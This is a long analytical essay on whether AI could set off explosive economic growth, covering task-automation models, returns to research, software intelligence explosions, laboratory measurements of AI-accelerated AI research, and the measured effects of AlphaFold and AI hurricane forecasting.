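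### The case for a faster explosion

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu start from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea. At a given level of technology, twice as many workers and machines produce twice as much. A larger economy also does more research, so output should more than double. For most of history, more output also fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth accelerated. The acceleration stopped when richer families began to have fewer children. An AI that could replace workers in general would restart it, because firms can use output to build more AI workers.

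Erdil and Besiroglu add that an AI workforce could grow much faster than any human population, and that rapid automation would cause a large jump in output even without this feedback. They consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and think most are unlikely to be decisive. They find explosive growth plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but do not think anyone can be highly confident of it.

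GATE, a model that the research group Epoch AI published in 2025, connects automation to spending on computing. Investors pay for chips and better algorithms, which let AI learn more tasks. Chips also determine how many copies of the AI can work at once, and the income from their work pays for more chips. In the model, growth can take off well before AI has learned the last task. GATE therefore derives the pace of automation from investment rather than from the historical record. But modelers still have to choose how much computing power each further share of tasks requires, with little evidence to guide them.

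Economic theory alone does not decide between these views. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) surveys economists' models and lists possible effects including slower or even negative growth, a permanently higher growth rate, growth that accelerates forever, and infinite output by a particular date. Jones and Tonetti think this literature, including the work of Erdil, Besiroglu and Epoch AI, shows what is possible in theory, and they see their own contribution as measuring automation and its effects.

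Critics reply that Jones and Tonetti are wrong to rely on measurements of the past. Jones and Tonetti do not simply assume slow automation, since firms in their model automate a task whenever it becomes profitable. But they set the rate at which ideas improve machines to match historical data, and slow automation follows largely from that. Coey objects that the model has only one stock of ideas, which improves machines across all tasks in fixed proportions. Real companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. Coey also suggests adding digital workers whose number grows with investment, since slowly improving human labour is the main drag on growth in the model.

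Bayesian Investor makes a bolder version of the criticism. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can apply what they learn in one task to another. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people at whatever tasks growth requires by about 2030, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. One reason is the evaluator METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, but extending this trend to physical work is a guess.

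The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI capabilities are exploding but do not expect economic growth to follow. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026), they show that a standard textbook model can produce an explosion with ordinary-looking numbers. But several conditions must all hold:

- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- People go on spending heavily on the things that machines make.
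- Firms invest enough, and someone can afford to buy the output.
- Cyber incidents caused by AI do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

Moll and Imas doubt that these conditions will hold. They think 4–5% a year is a more reasonable baseline for growth over the next ten to fifteen years, and have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They also recommend thinking about the level of income before its growth rate. People become twice as rich in fifteen years if growth is 4.7% a year, and ten times as rich if it is 16.6%. After thirty years at the higher rate, they are a hundred times as rich.

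The condition about investment matters even if machines can do everything. In the economy where Y = BK, with B at 0.8, capital grows by 11% a year when people invest 20% of output, but by only 3% when they invest 10%. Automation could reduce investment by lowering the incomes of people who save part of their wages, or raise it by giving more income to owners of capital who save a lot. A model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde gives annual growth of either 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026).

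### Would automating office work be enough?

AI has so far advanced much faster at cognitive work than robots have at physical work. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) helps us judge how much this matters by distinguishing bottleneck work, without which growth cannot continue, from supplementary work, which need not hold growth back. Generating electricity is presumably bottleneck work, while live theatre is probably supplementary. In Restrepo's model, the economy automates all the bottleneck work as computing power increases, and output then grows in step with computing power. People may still do some supplementary work, but their share of income falls towards zero.

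On this account, explosive growth requires automating only bottleneck work. But Restrepo assumes AGI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power, and an AI that can work only through a computer falls well short of that. People would still have to build and repair factories, mines and power lines. If nothing else changed, free cognitive work would bring only a one-off gain, and growth would then depend on how fast physical work improved.

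AI engineers could speed that up by designing better robots. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, and thinks ordinary hardware engineering is now a bigger obstacle than software. Bayesian Investor reads Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation as putting this in the 2040s or later, which could explain most of their disagreement about growth. Self-driving cars are a reason for caution. Jones notes that they have taken more than twenty years since DARPA, a US military research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005. Driving is also only one physical task, and roads are more orderly than most building sites or homes.

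Explosive growth might only require robots to do the physical work needed to make more AI and more robots, rather than all the physical work in the economy. *Explosive growth from substitution* considers whether the AI sector and its whole supply chain could run with little labour. If chip factories, power stations and the mines that supply them needed hardly any people, the sector could expand without waiting for hairdressers or nurses to become more productive. Nobody seems to have seriously estimated how much labour this supply chain uses or how quickly that amount is changing. Such an estimate would concern the present economy, so it would not require any guess about future AI.

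A sector that can reproduce itself would still need customers. If it made up 1% of the economy, doubled its output every year and its prices did not fall, it would be larger than the rest of the economy within seven years. But its products would become much cheaper, and if people spent the savings on housing, care or other things robots did not make, its share of the economy might stay small. A sector that doubles every year but keeps a constant 5% share adds only about 5 percentage points to annual growth. Moll and Imas expect such demand to persist, including for personal services where human contact is part of the product and for goods that depend on scarce physical inputs. In Restrepo's terms, some work that looks supplementary may turn out to be a bottleneck because people want it enough to keep spending a substantial share of their money on it.

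Bayesian Investor agrees that weak links will remain after 2030 but expects most of them to be limits such as energy supply. In that case, replacing the last workers would not by itself make growth explode. In the calculation with Y = BK, capital can multiply freely, but scarce land, metals or electricity would prevent that.

### How quickly can organisations change?

Even a machine that can do a job cheaply may take years to enter general use. This is central to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. They expect AI to spread as those did, with new methods leading to products and organisations gradually adapting to them. In some fields, use lags behind invention by decades, largely because mistakes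 would be dangerous. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish inventing a method, such as language models, from building a product on it, such as an AI code editor. Individuals then start using the product for simple things, and larger changes in how people work come last. A model's high test scores are weak evidence of how far its products have moved through these stages.

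They held to this view after AI had improved a great deal. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but that human and organisational change will do more to determine the pace. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to check that drugs are safe. Kapoor and colleagues think this delay might be shortened, and ask whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing and how regulators would have to change to allow it.

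The best reply is that new companies may matter more than average ones. A century ago, factory owners had to rebuild their plants to benefit from electric motors. A new company designed around AI would not need to reorganise in this way, and it could take customers from companies that adapt slowly. Existing firms might also need less reorganisation than they did for earlier technologies if AI could do the whole job of a remote employee. Bayesian Investor adds that the fastest-growing companies may not need the tasks that are hardest to automate, such as caring for people with dementia.

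This reply is strongest for software, which a company can distribute almost instantly, and much weaker for drugs or power stations. A new drug company can use as many AI chemists as it likes, but patients still take time to recover or develop side effects. Messer thinks productivity will not jump until existing companies stop using AI mainly to cut costs and start using it to build new things. The absence of a boom in the statistics is consistent with the argument from slow adoption, but also with adoption suddenly speeding up later, once AI can do whole jobs.

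Slow adoption lowers x, the fraction of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. If AI could do every remaining task tomorrow, but firms automated only 5% of those left each year, the formula would give growth of about 7.6% a year at σ = 0.3. That would be among the fastest growth rates any country has sustained, but only a quarter of the explosive rate.

### Breadth without a single general system

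In the task-based models, explosive growth requires machines that cover almost all essential work, but no single machine has to be general. Jones and Tonetti's equations give each task its own machine productivity. Output would be the same whether one system did all the tasks or thousands of specialised systems did one each, provided their costs and abilities were the same. A group of systems could therefore cause explosive growth without any of them being an AGI. A system strong in only one field could not cause it by replacing workers in that field, because the other fields would soon hold growth back.

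Generality makes more difference to the speed of automation. The historical rate of 1.7% a year mostly reflects people developing a separate machine for each task, with its own engineers and market. To reach 21% a year in the same way, they would have to automate the remaining tasks, which are often the hardest, twelve times as fast. A model that learns many tasks at once could get there sooner, even if it were much better at some tasks than others and specialised systems filled some of its gaps. But the gaps that matter most for growth are in the tasks where machines are still worst, and further gains in a model's strongest subjects do little to close them.

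## Can automating research alone set off an explosion?

An AI that replaced every accountant would make accounting very cheap but leave most other work about as productive as before. Research is different because its results make later work more productive, including later research. For example, a better method of training AI produces a better AI, which can help researchers find the next method. If this loop is strong enough, automating research alone might set off an explosion that would otherwise require automating nearly all essential work.

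### Diminishing returns to ideas

Ideas tend to get harder to find, and the loop has to overcome this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples from AI. Developers made large early gains by removing duplicated text from the web pages they used for training, and by correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learned from. They can't repeat those gains, so each further improvement takes more effort than the last.

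Returns to research measure how serious this problem is. They are the number of times a technology's level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied computer chips in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, or roughly 21 times. By the end, each doubling took more than eighteen times as much research effort as at the start. Research effort had therefore doubled a little over four times while the number of transistors doubled 21 times, so the returns were about five.

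The usual equation for technological progress is

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. λ is at most one and falls as researchers duplicate more of each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The returns to research, r, equal λ/β.

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A. If nobody duplicates anyone's work (λ = 1), each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings get faster if returns (r) are above one and slower if they are below one. If returns are 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about eight and a half months, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes 3.4 years. If returns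 are 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows down even though machines do all the work.

Above that threshold, a software intelligence explosion occurs, in which AI progress keeps accelerating on its own, without more chips or human researchers. Tadepalli collects several published estimates of the returns to software research and adds a new one.

| What the estimate is based on | Central estimate | Range |
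|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Efficiency trends in several fields | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are slightly above one, but most of the ranges extend below it. So even fully automating software research might or might not lead to an explosion.

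### Adding hardware and the rest of the economy

Better AI can also design better chips and earn the money to buy more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine these effects in one model of the economy. It has four activities: producing goods, software research, hardware research, and general research on everything else. If f is the share of tasks that AI does in each, growth becomes explosive when

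f(production) + f(software) + 5 · f(hardware) + 0.53 · f(general) > 1

Effective compute is the number of chips multiplied by the power of each chip and the efficiency of the software. If it rises by 1% and AI does 20% of production tasks, output rises by 0.2%, which pays for 0.2% more chips. If AI also does 20% of the tasks in hardware research, research effort there rises by 0.2%. Because the returns to that research are five, chips become 1% more powerful. Software research adds to effective compute in the same way, and general research adds to it by raising output, which pays for more chips. When all the contributions add up to more than 1%, each round of growth is larger than the one that caused it.

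The condition gives very different thresholds depending on where the automation takes place.

| Where AI does an equal share of the tasks | Sum of the weights | Share needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| All four activities | 7.53 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | about 100% |

Hardware research has such a large effect in this model because chips have responded better to research than other technologies have. Software research alone is on the borderline for an explosion. If its returns were 1.2, AI would need to do only 83% of the tasks, but if they were 0.83, as in chess, even doing all of them would not be enough. Automating all production and no research also brings the sum to exactly one, as in the economy where Y = BK.

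Combining automation across sectors makes an explosion easier to reach. In one simulation, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. The 5% matters a great deal because it raises the sum from 1 to about 1.33.

These thresholds are probably much too low, because the formula assumes no bottlenecks, as in Zeira's model, where the elasticity of substitution σ is one. The history of chip design makes that assumption hard to believe. For decades, engineers have used software to simulate circuits, check designs and route wiring, all tasks they once did by hand. If every such task counted towards the automated share, hardware research would probably have passed 20% long ago. Chips did improve extremely fast, but at a fairly steady rate, and the industry had to keep hiring more researchers to maintain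 that rate, as one would expect from the Baumol effect.

### How fast the human share must shrink

When σ is below one, the human tasks put a ceiling on research however much computing power the machines have. If L is the amount of research that people could do alone and f is the share of tasks AI can do, the ceiling is

L / (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ))

If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks (σ) is 0.5, automating half the tasks can raise research output at most fourfold, even if researchers move to the tasks that AI cannot do. Automating three quarters can raise it at most sixteenfold, and automating 90% at most a hundredfold.

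A central argument of *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by Benjamin Jones, a co-author of the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, is that in research, as elsewhere, an AI's skill at some tasks soon matters less than the range of tasks it can do. In the example at σ = 0.5, a perfect system for half the tasks would be less useful than a system that did three quarters of them and raised research output only fivefold. This puts specialised systems at a disadvantage, because their strength is usually skill rather than range.

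The ceiling does not rule out an explosion, because it rises as AI learns more tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. The required pace can be calculated for a case where software research has returns of about one and research effort must double every year to sustain progress. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling doubles when the share of tasks done by people falls by 29%. If people start with half the tasks, they must do no more than 35% after one year, 25% after two, and 1.6% after ten. At σ = 0.3, their share would have to fall by 38% a year.

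These rates are about twenty times Jones and Tonetti's historical rate of 1.7% a year for US private business. Such speed is more plausible in one digital field than across the economy, because a digital field has no shops or hospitals to reorganise, and the people who build its tools are also the first to use them.

### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli's model gives researchers a way to try to measure this speed condition. It distinguishes between capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power on those tasks. Earlier models of software explosions treated research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

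AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve. If only efficiency improves, AI needs almost no computing power for the tasks it can already do, but the tasks that still need humans limit progress. If only capability improves, AI can attempt more tasks, but a fixed number of chips has to cover all of them, so the number of artificial researchers does not grow while ideas keep getting harder to find. In the long run, the slower of the two improvements sets the pace of progress, however fast the other is.

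In the model, an explosion can also happen without full automation. Humans always do some of the tasks, but their share shrinks towards zero, and an explosion can occur if it shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli estimates the two returns by comparing rates of improvement with the growth of research effort. All the rates are continuous, so 0.69 a year means doubling in a year.

The returns to research on AI efficiency are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. The computing power needed for a given result has fallen at a continuous rate of about 0.92 a year, which makes AI about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Research staff at the leading companies grew at a rate of about 0.86 a year. The returns are therefore 0.92/0.86, or about 1.07.

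Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a public list of all the tasks in AI research. Anthropic has catalogued its own research in 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it publishes only the totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. The calculation has four steps:

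- Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled every 131 days, a growth rate of 1.93 a year.
- About 46% of that growth came from better software, and the rest from more computing power, which an explosion in software alone could not count on.
- Long tasks make up a shrinking part of all work. Judging by METR's own test tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do.
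- At σ = 0.61, the human share must shrink at a rate of at least 0.34 a year, or about 28%. The estimates imply that it shrinks at about 1.16 a year, or 69%.

Dividing the second rate by the first gives capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold. But METR tests AI on well-defined tasks with known solutions, and a project that takes a person a month may be hard for reasons other than its length. If choosing a promising line of research takes a few minutes and AI is bad at it, a longer time horizon does not remove that bottleneck.

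To allow for errors in the inputs, Tadepalli varied them across 200,000 simulations. Both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of the simulations. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37%, only the capability condition failed in 7%, and both failed in the remaining 7%. The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an explosion. But the simulations show that small changes in uncertain inputs can reverse the answer.

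Efficiency progress is the largest uncertainty. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations where it was slowest, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth had one. Estimates of its rate range from 1.17 a year, based on the prices of running openly available models, to 0.09, based on experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They traced a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefits grow with computing power, and only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. With a fixed supply of chips, much of the past progress might therefore not continue. Using 0.09 alone would put the efficiency returns at about 0.1, which would rule out a software explosion.

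Tadepalli's model also leaves out some ways AI could do better. A system with much better judgment than any person about which ideas to pursue would count only as more efficient at that task, though some forecasters think such judgment could drive an explosion by itself. People also always keep some of the work in the model, so it cannot describe what happens if AI takes over all of it.

### Experiments need computing power

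Even a perfect AI researcher would have to test ideas by training models, and that takes chips. Tadepalli's model counts the computing power that runs the AI researchers but leaves out the computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

Suppose research effort is the square root of the product of researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, so that the two are equally important. Doubling the labour then raises research effort by only 41% if the number of chips stays the same. A software explosion would require returns to research above two, instead of above one. Every central estimate in Tadepalli's collection is below two. If experiments and labour were strict complements, like cars and drivers, extra AI labour would be useless once researchers had as many ideas as they could test.

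One reply is that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a model needs half the computing power to reach the same level, researchers can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, which would move the threshold back to one. But this works only if small experiments are informative, and the results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many of the most valuable changes show their full benefit only in large models. Estimates of how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research range from not at all to quite easily, so the historical data do not settle the question.

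More chips would also remove the bottleneck. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, higher output pays for more chips, and hardware research makes each chip better. This loop has the highest returns, which makes it the stronger case for an eventual explosion, but it is slower than a software loop because chip factories take years to build. A fast explosion is therefore most plausible in software, although returns there are close to the minimum an explosion needs.

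### What the laboratories have measured

By late 2026 there was direct evidence from companies that use AI to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

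The estimate uses an index that combines many AI tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score for Anthropic's models has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The lower figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies fit their models more closely to the tests.

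METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Outsiders can check the calculation of the 1.9 figure much better than they can check METR's judgment that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

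If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates this speed-up from METR's result. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments are equally important, labour would have to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas have also become harder to find during the faster period, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

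The agreement between ten and twelve is weak support, because people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but that does not make people better at estimating the time saved.

Thomas Kwa of METR argues that bottlenecks limit the gains from faster programming. If researchers spent half their time on coding before AI, and the other half is a strict bottleneck, then improvements in coding can at most double their output, which rules out a tenfold increase in labour. So if METR is right about the doubling and its cause, either AI already helps with much more than coding, or experiments limit progress less than Cotra assumes. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

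METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the coming year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Cotra both point out that a naive extrapolation leads to an explosion within about a year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI.) A single doubling of the pace is poor evidence for that extrapolation. It is consistent with returns above one, but also with a large one-off boost from AI followed by diminishing returns. Anthropic's computing power and staff were also growing, whereas models of a software explosion assume both stay constant.

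OpenAI measures something closer to the share of tasks that AI can do. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Task | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
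| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | none given | 79% (August–October) |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | none given | 25% (August–October) |

The success rates roughly doubled or better in seven months. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so better AI may not explain all of the increase. The rates also cover only the work that researchers chose to hand over, not all research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported in September that people still set research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. Those decisions may take little time, but they could become a weak link.

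The 25% matters more given Tadepalli's result, because code that runs models with less compute raises efficiency, the slower of the two kinds of progress in 80% of the simulations. OpenAI's agents are therefore still unreliable at one of the jobs that matter most for a software explosion. They can still be useful without finishing the job alone, because a person can take over a half-completed task.

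OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Researchers apparently value both, and see the agents as a substitute for a substantial part of either. The question was hypothetical, though, and a 40% cut in staff is a much smaller change than a tenfold change in labour.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly as of October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The next month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. These reports show that automating most coding can leave the pace of progress nearly unchanged, at least for a time. They don't show which company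 is furthest ahead, because the companies use different measures.

The measurements make it likely that AI models already speed up AI research at some companies, even though they fail at many research tasks. They do not yet show that the acceleration sustains itself. A better test would be whether progress keeps getting faster after growth in computing power slows.

### How far can specialised tools go?

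The agents at Anthropic and OpenAI are general-purpose models. Google has also used much narrower tools to improve the technology behind AI, and its results give some idea of how far a specialised system could take the feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI.

AlphaChip arranges the large components of a computer chip. It places them one at a time, receives a score for the finished layout based on factors such as wiring length, and learns from many attempts. Google has used it in several generations of the chips that train and run its AI. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaChip had shortened the wiring in part of a recent chip by about 6% compared with human designers. Other researchers have disputed how much better it is than conventional design software.

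AlphaChip creates a feedback loop by improving the chips that later AI runs on, but it automates only layout, one step in a long process. Engineers still have to choose what the chip should do, design its circuits and develop the manufacturing process. If layout made up 1% of hardware research, automating it would add only 0.05 to the sum in Davidson and colleagues' condition, even on their optimistic assumption of no bottlenecks. To reach the threshold through hardware research alone, specialised tools would have to automate about twenty tasks of that size, and with bottlenecks they would then have to keep automating more.

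AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, covers more ground. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Google DeepMind reported several uses within the company:

- A better rule for distributing work among its data centres recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average.
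- A faster version of one calculation used in training Gemini made that calculation 23% quicker and cut the total training time by 1%.
- AlphaEvolve also found a simplification for a circuit in one of Google's AI chips.

These savings are valuable to a company of Google's size but small compared with the normal pace of AI progress. If efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year, as in Tadepalli's main estimate, a 1% saving equals about four days of progress. The difference between 23% and 1% is also a small example of a weak link, because most of the training time went to other calculations.

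AlphaEvolve works only where a computer can score an answer automatically and fairly quickly, so it can be used to shorten a calculation but not to decide whether a new kind of model is worth a year of work. Although its role is limited, it relies on general-purpose models to generate proposals, so its success is little evidence of what a system trained only for AI research could do. Narrow tools can make the loop somewhat faster, but on present evidence most of the acceleration comes from broad models that can move between programming, mathematics, data analysis and reading.

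### Would a complete AI researcher still be narrow?

An AI that did every task in AI research would work in only one field, but it would need many abilities. It would have to read papers, write and repair large programs, plan weeks-long experiments, recognise when a surprising result is a mistake, and decide what to try next. These tasks would require most of the abilities on Hendrycks and colleagues' list, including the long-term memory that GPT-5 lacked. Morris and colleagues' scheme requires a general system to be able to learn new skills, and research into unsolved problems requires little else.

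An AI that can automate AI research might still know nothing about law or be a poor teacher. But it could train another system to fill the gap if suitable data existed. The combination might then qualify as general by Burnell and colleagues' standard, which counts the other AI that a system can call on. Drexler has argued that such automated development would not require a single agent with goals of its own, so the systems could have broad abilities together even if no one system had them all. Some gaps would take longer to close, especially where learning requires robots, patients or years of observation.

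An AI that can do all of a researcher's work is thus a poor example of narrow AI, but neither model requires one at the start. In Davidson and colleagues' model, an explosion can begin when AI does a modest share of the work in several sectors, and in Tadepalli's, people always do some of the research. AI systems with uneven abilities could therefore set off an explosion before anyone built an AGI. To keep it going, however, they would have to take over the remaining research tasks so quickly that they would probably not stay narrow for long.

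## What have specialised systems changed so far?

If specialised systems can transform the world, the most successful ones should already show signs of doing so. AlphaFold, AI hurricane forecasts and the algorithms that rank posts on social media have been in use long enough for researchers to measure some of their effects.

### AlphaFold and the search for drugs

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, starts from the order of amino acids in the chain and looks up related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as proteins evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein. The system uses such clues to estimate where the amino acids sit relative to one another, turns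 the estimates into a 3D structure, and runs the result through its neural network several more times to refine it. It also gives a confidence score for each part. It learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had published since the 1970s, and few other fields have such a large and reliable record to learn from.

In 2022 Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute put the predicted structures of more than 200 million proteins online, about a thousand times as many as researchers had solved by experiment. The database is free, and by late 2025 more than three million researchers had used it.

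The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, estimated in 2025 that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Part of the difference may be because more productive laboratories adopt new tools sooner. A prediction tool can lead to more experiments because a predicted shape helps researchers interpret their measurements, though they still need to make those measurements. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2024) compared predictions with experimental data and found that even very confident predictions often had errors in the details.

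AlphaFold is also useful to fewer scientists than its fame suggests. According to sciencenews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, Fengli Xu of Tsinghua University sometimes asks lecture audiences whether it would help with their projects, and few people raise their hands. When he offers them a junior PhD student instead, 80 to 90% say yes.

People hoped above all that AlphaFold would lead to new drugs. A drug usually works by binding to a protein, so knowing the protein's shape helps chemists design one. In 2023 the company Insilico Medicine and its academic partners used a predicted structure to find a molecule that binds to CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer. They found it in 30 days and made only seven compounds. But testing drugs in people takes up most of the development time, and most failures happen at that stage.

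*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted trial results for molecules from many AI methods, most of them older than AlphaFold 2. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and 21 of the 24 molecules that had completed it succeeded (88%, compared with a usual rate of 40–65%). Phase 2 tests whether a drug works, and four of the ten that had completed it succeeded, which is about the usual rate. The samples are small, but the difference between the phases makes sense. AI has become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but phase 2 often fails because the chosen protein matters less to the disease than researchers thought, and knowing the protein's shape does not prevent that mistake.

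Insilico's rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is one of the clearest examples of an AI-developed drug, because AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. The company took about 18 months to go from the target to a candidate drug. Phase 1 trials began in 2022, and the phase 2a results came out in 2025. Over twelve weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. Each of these groups had fewer than twenty patients, so the company still needs larger trials.

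Takeda reported in December 2025 that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, had succeeded in two phase 3 trials, though the drug's designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning. As of January 2026, no regulator had approved a drug designed by AI. Isomorphic Labs, the company founded to build on AlphaFold, had not yet begun a trial and hoped to start one by the end of the year.

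If a drug takes twelve years to develop and four of them come before the trials, designing it instantly would save only a third of the time. A higher success rate would help more. Jayatunga and colleagues calculate that if the early success rates they found hold, a molecule's chance of getting through all three trial phases would rise from 5–10% to about 9–18%. That would nearly double the number of drugs from the same number of trials, which would be a large gain for medicine but far from explosive growth.

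### Hurricane forecasts

Traditional weather models start with current conditions and solve the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains that AI models start with the same conditions but apply patterns learned from decades of past weather. This makes them much faster, so forecasters may soon be able to compare thousands of possible outcomes for one storm.

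The US National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's hurricane model in 2025. At the end of each season, the center measures how far forecasts were from a storm's actual position (the track) and maximum wind speed (the intensity). The table combines the center's 2025 results, from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), with figures for most of the 2026 season, from *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026).

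| Season | Track | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2025 | slightly better than official forecasts up to 3 days ahead | about equal to official forecasts |
| Eastern Pacific, 2025 | better than official forecasts 2–5 days ahead | best single model up to 2 days ahead, but behind regional hurricane models after that |
| Atlantic and Pacific, 2026 (to 6 September) | up to 30% better than official forecasts, with the largest gain at 5 days | about equal to official forecasts |

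In the Atlantic in 2025, the official five-day cyclone forecast was wrong by 300 kilometres on average, so a 30% improvement would be worth about 90 kilometres. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes the benefit as an extra day of warning. But Cangialosi and colleagues report that errors four and five days ahead fell by 60–70% over the past twenty years, nearly all of it before AI models arrived. At that pace, a 30% improvement equals about six to eight years of progress.

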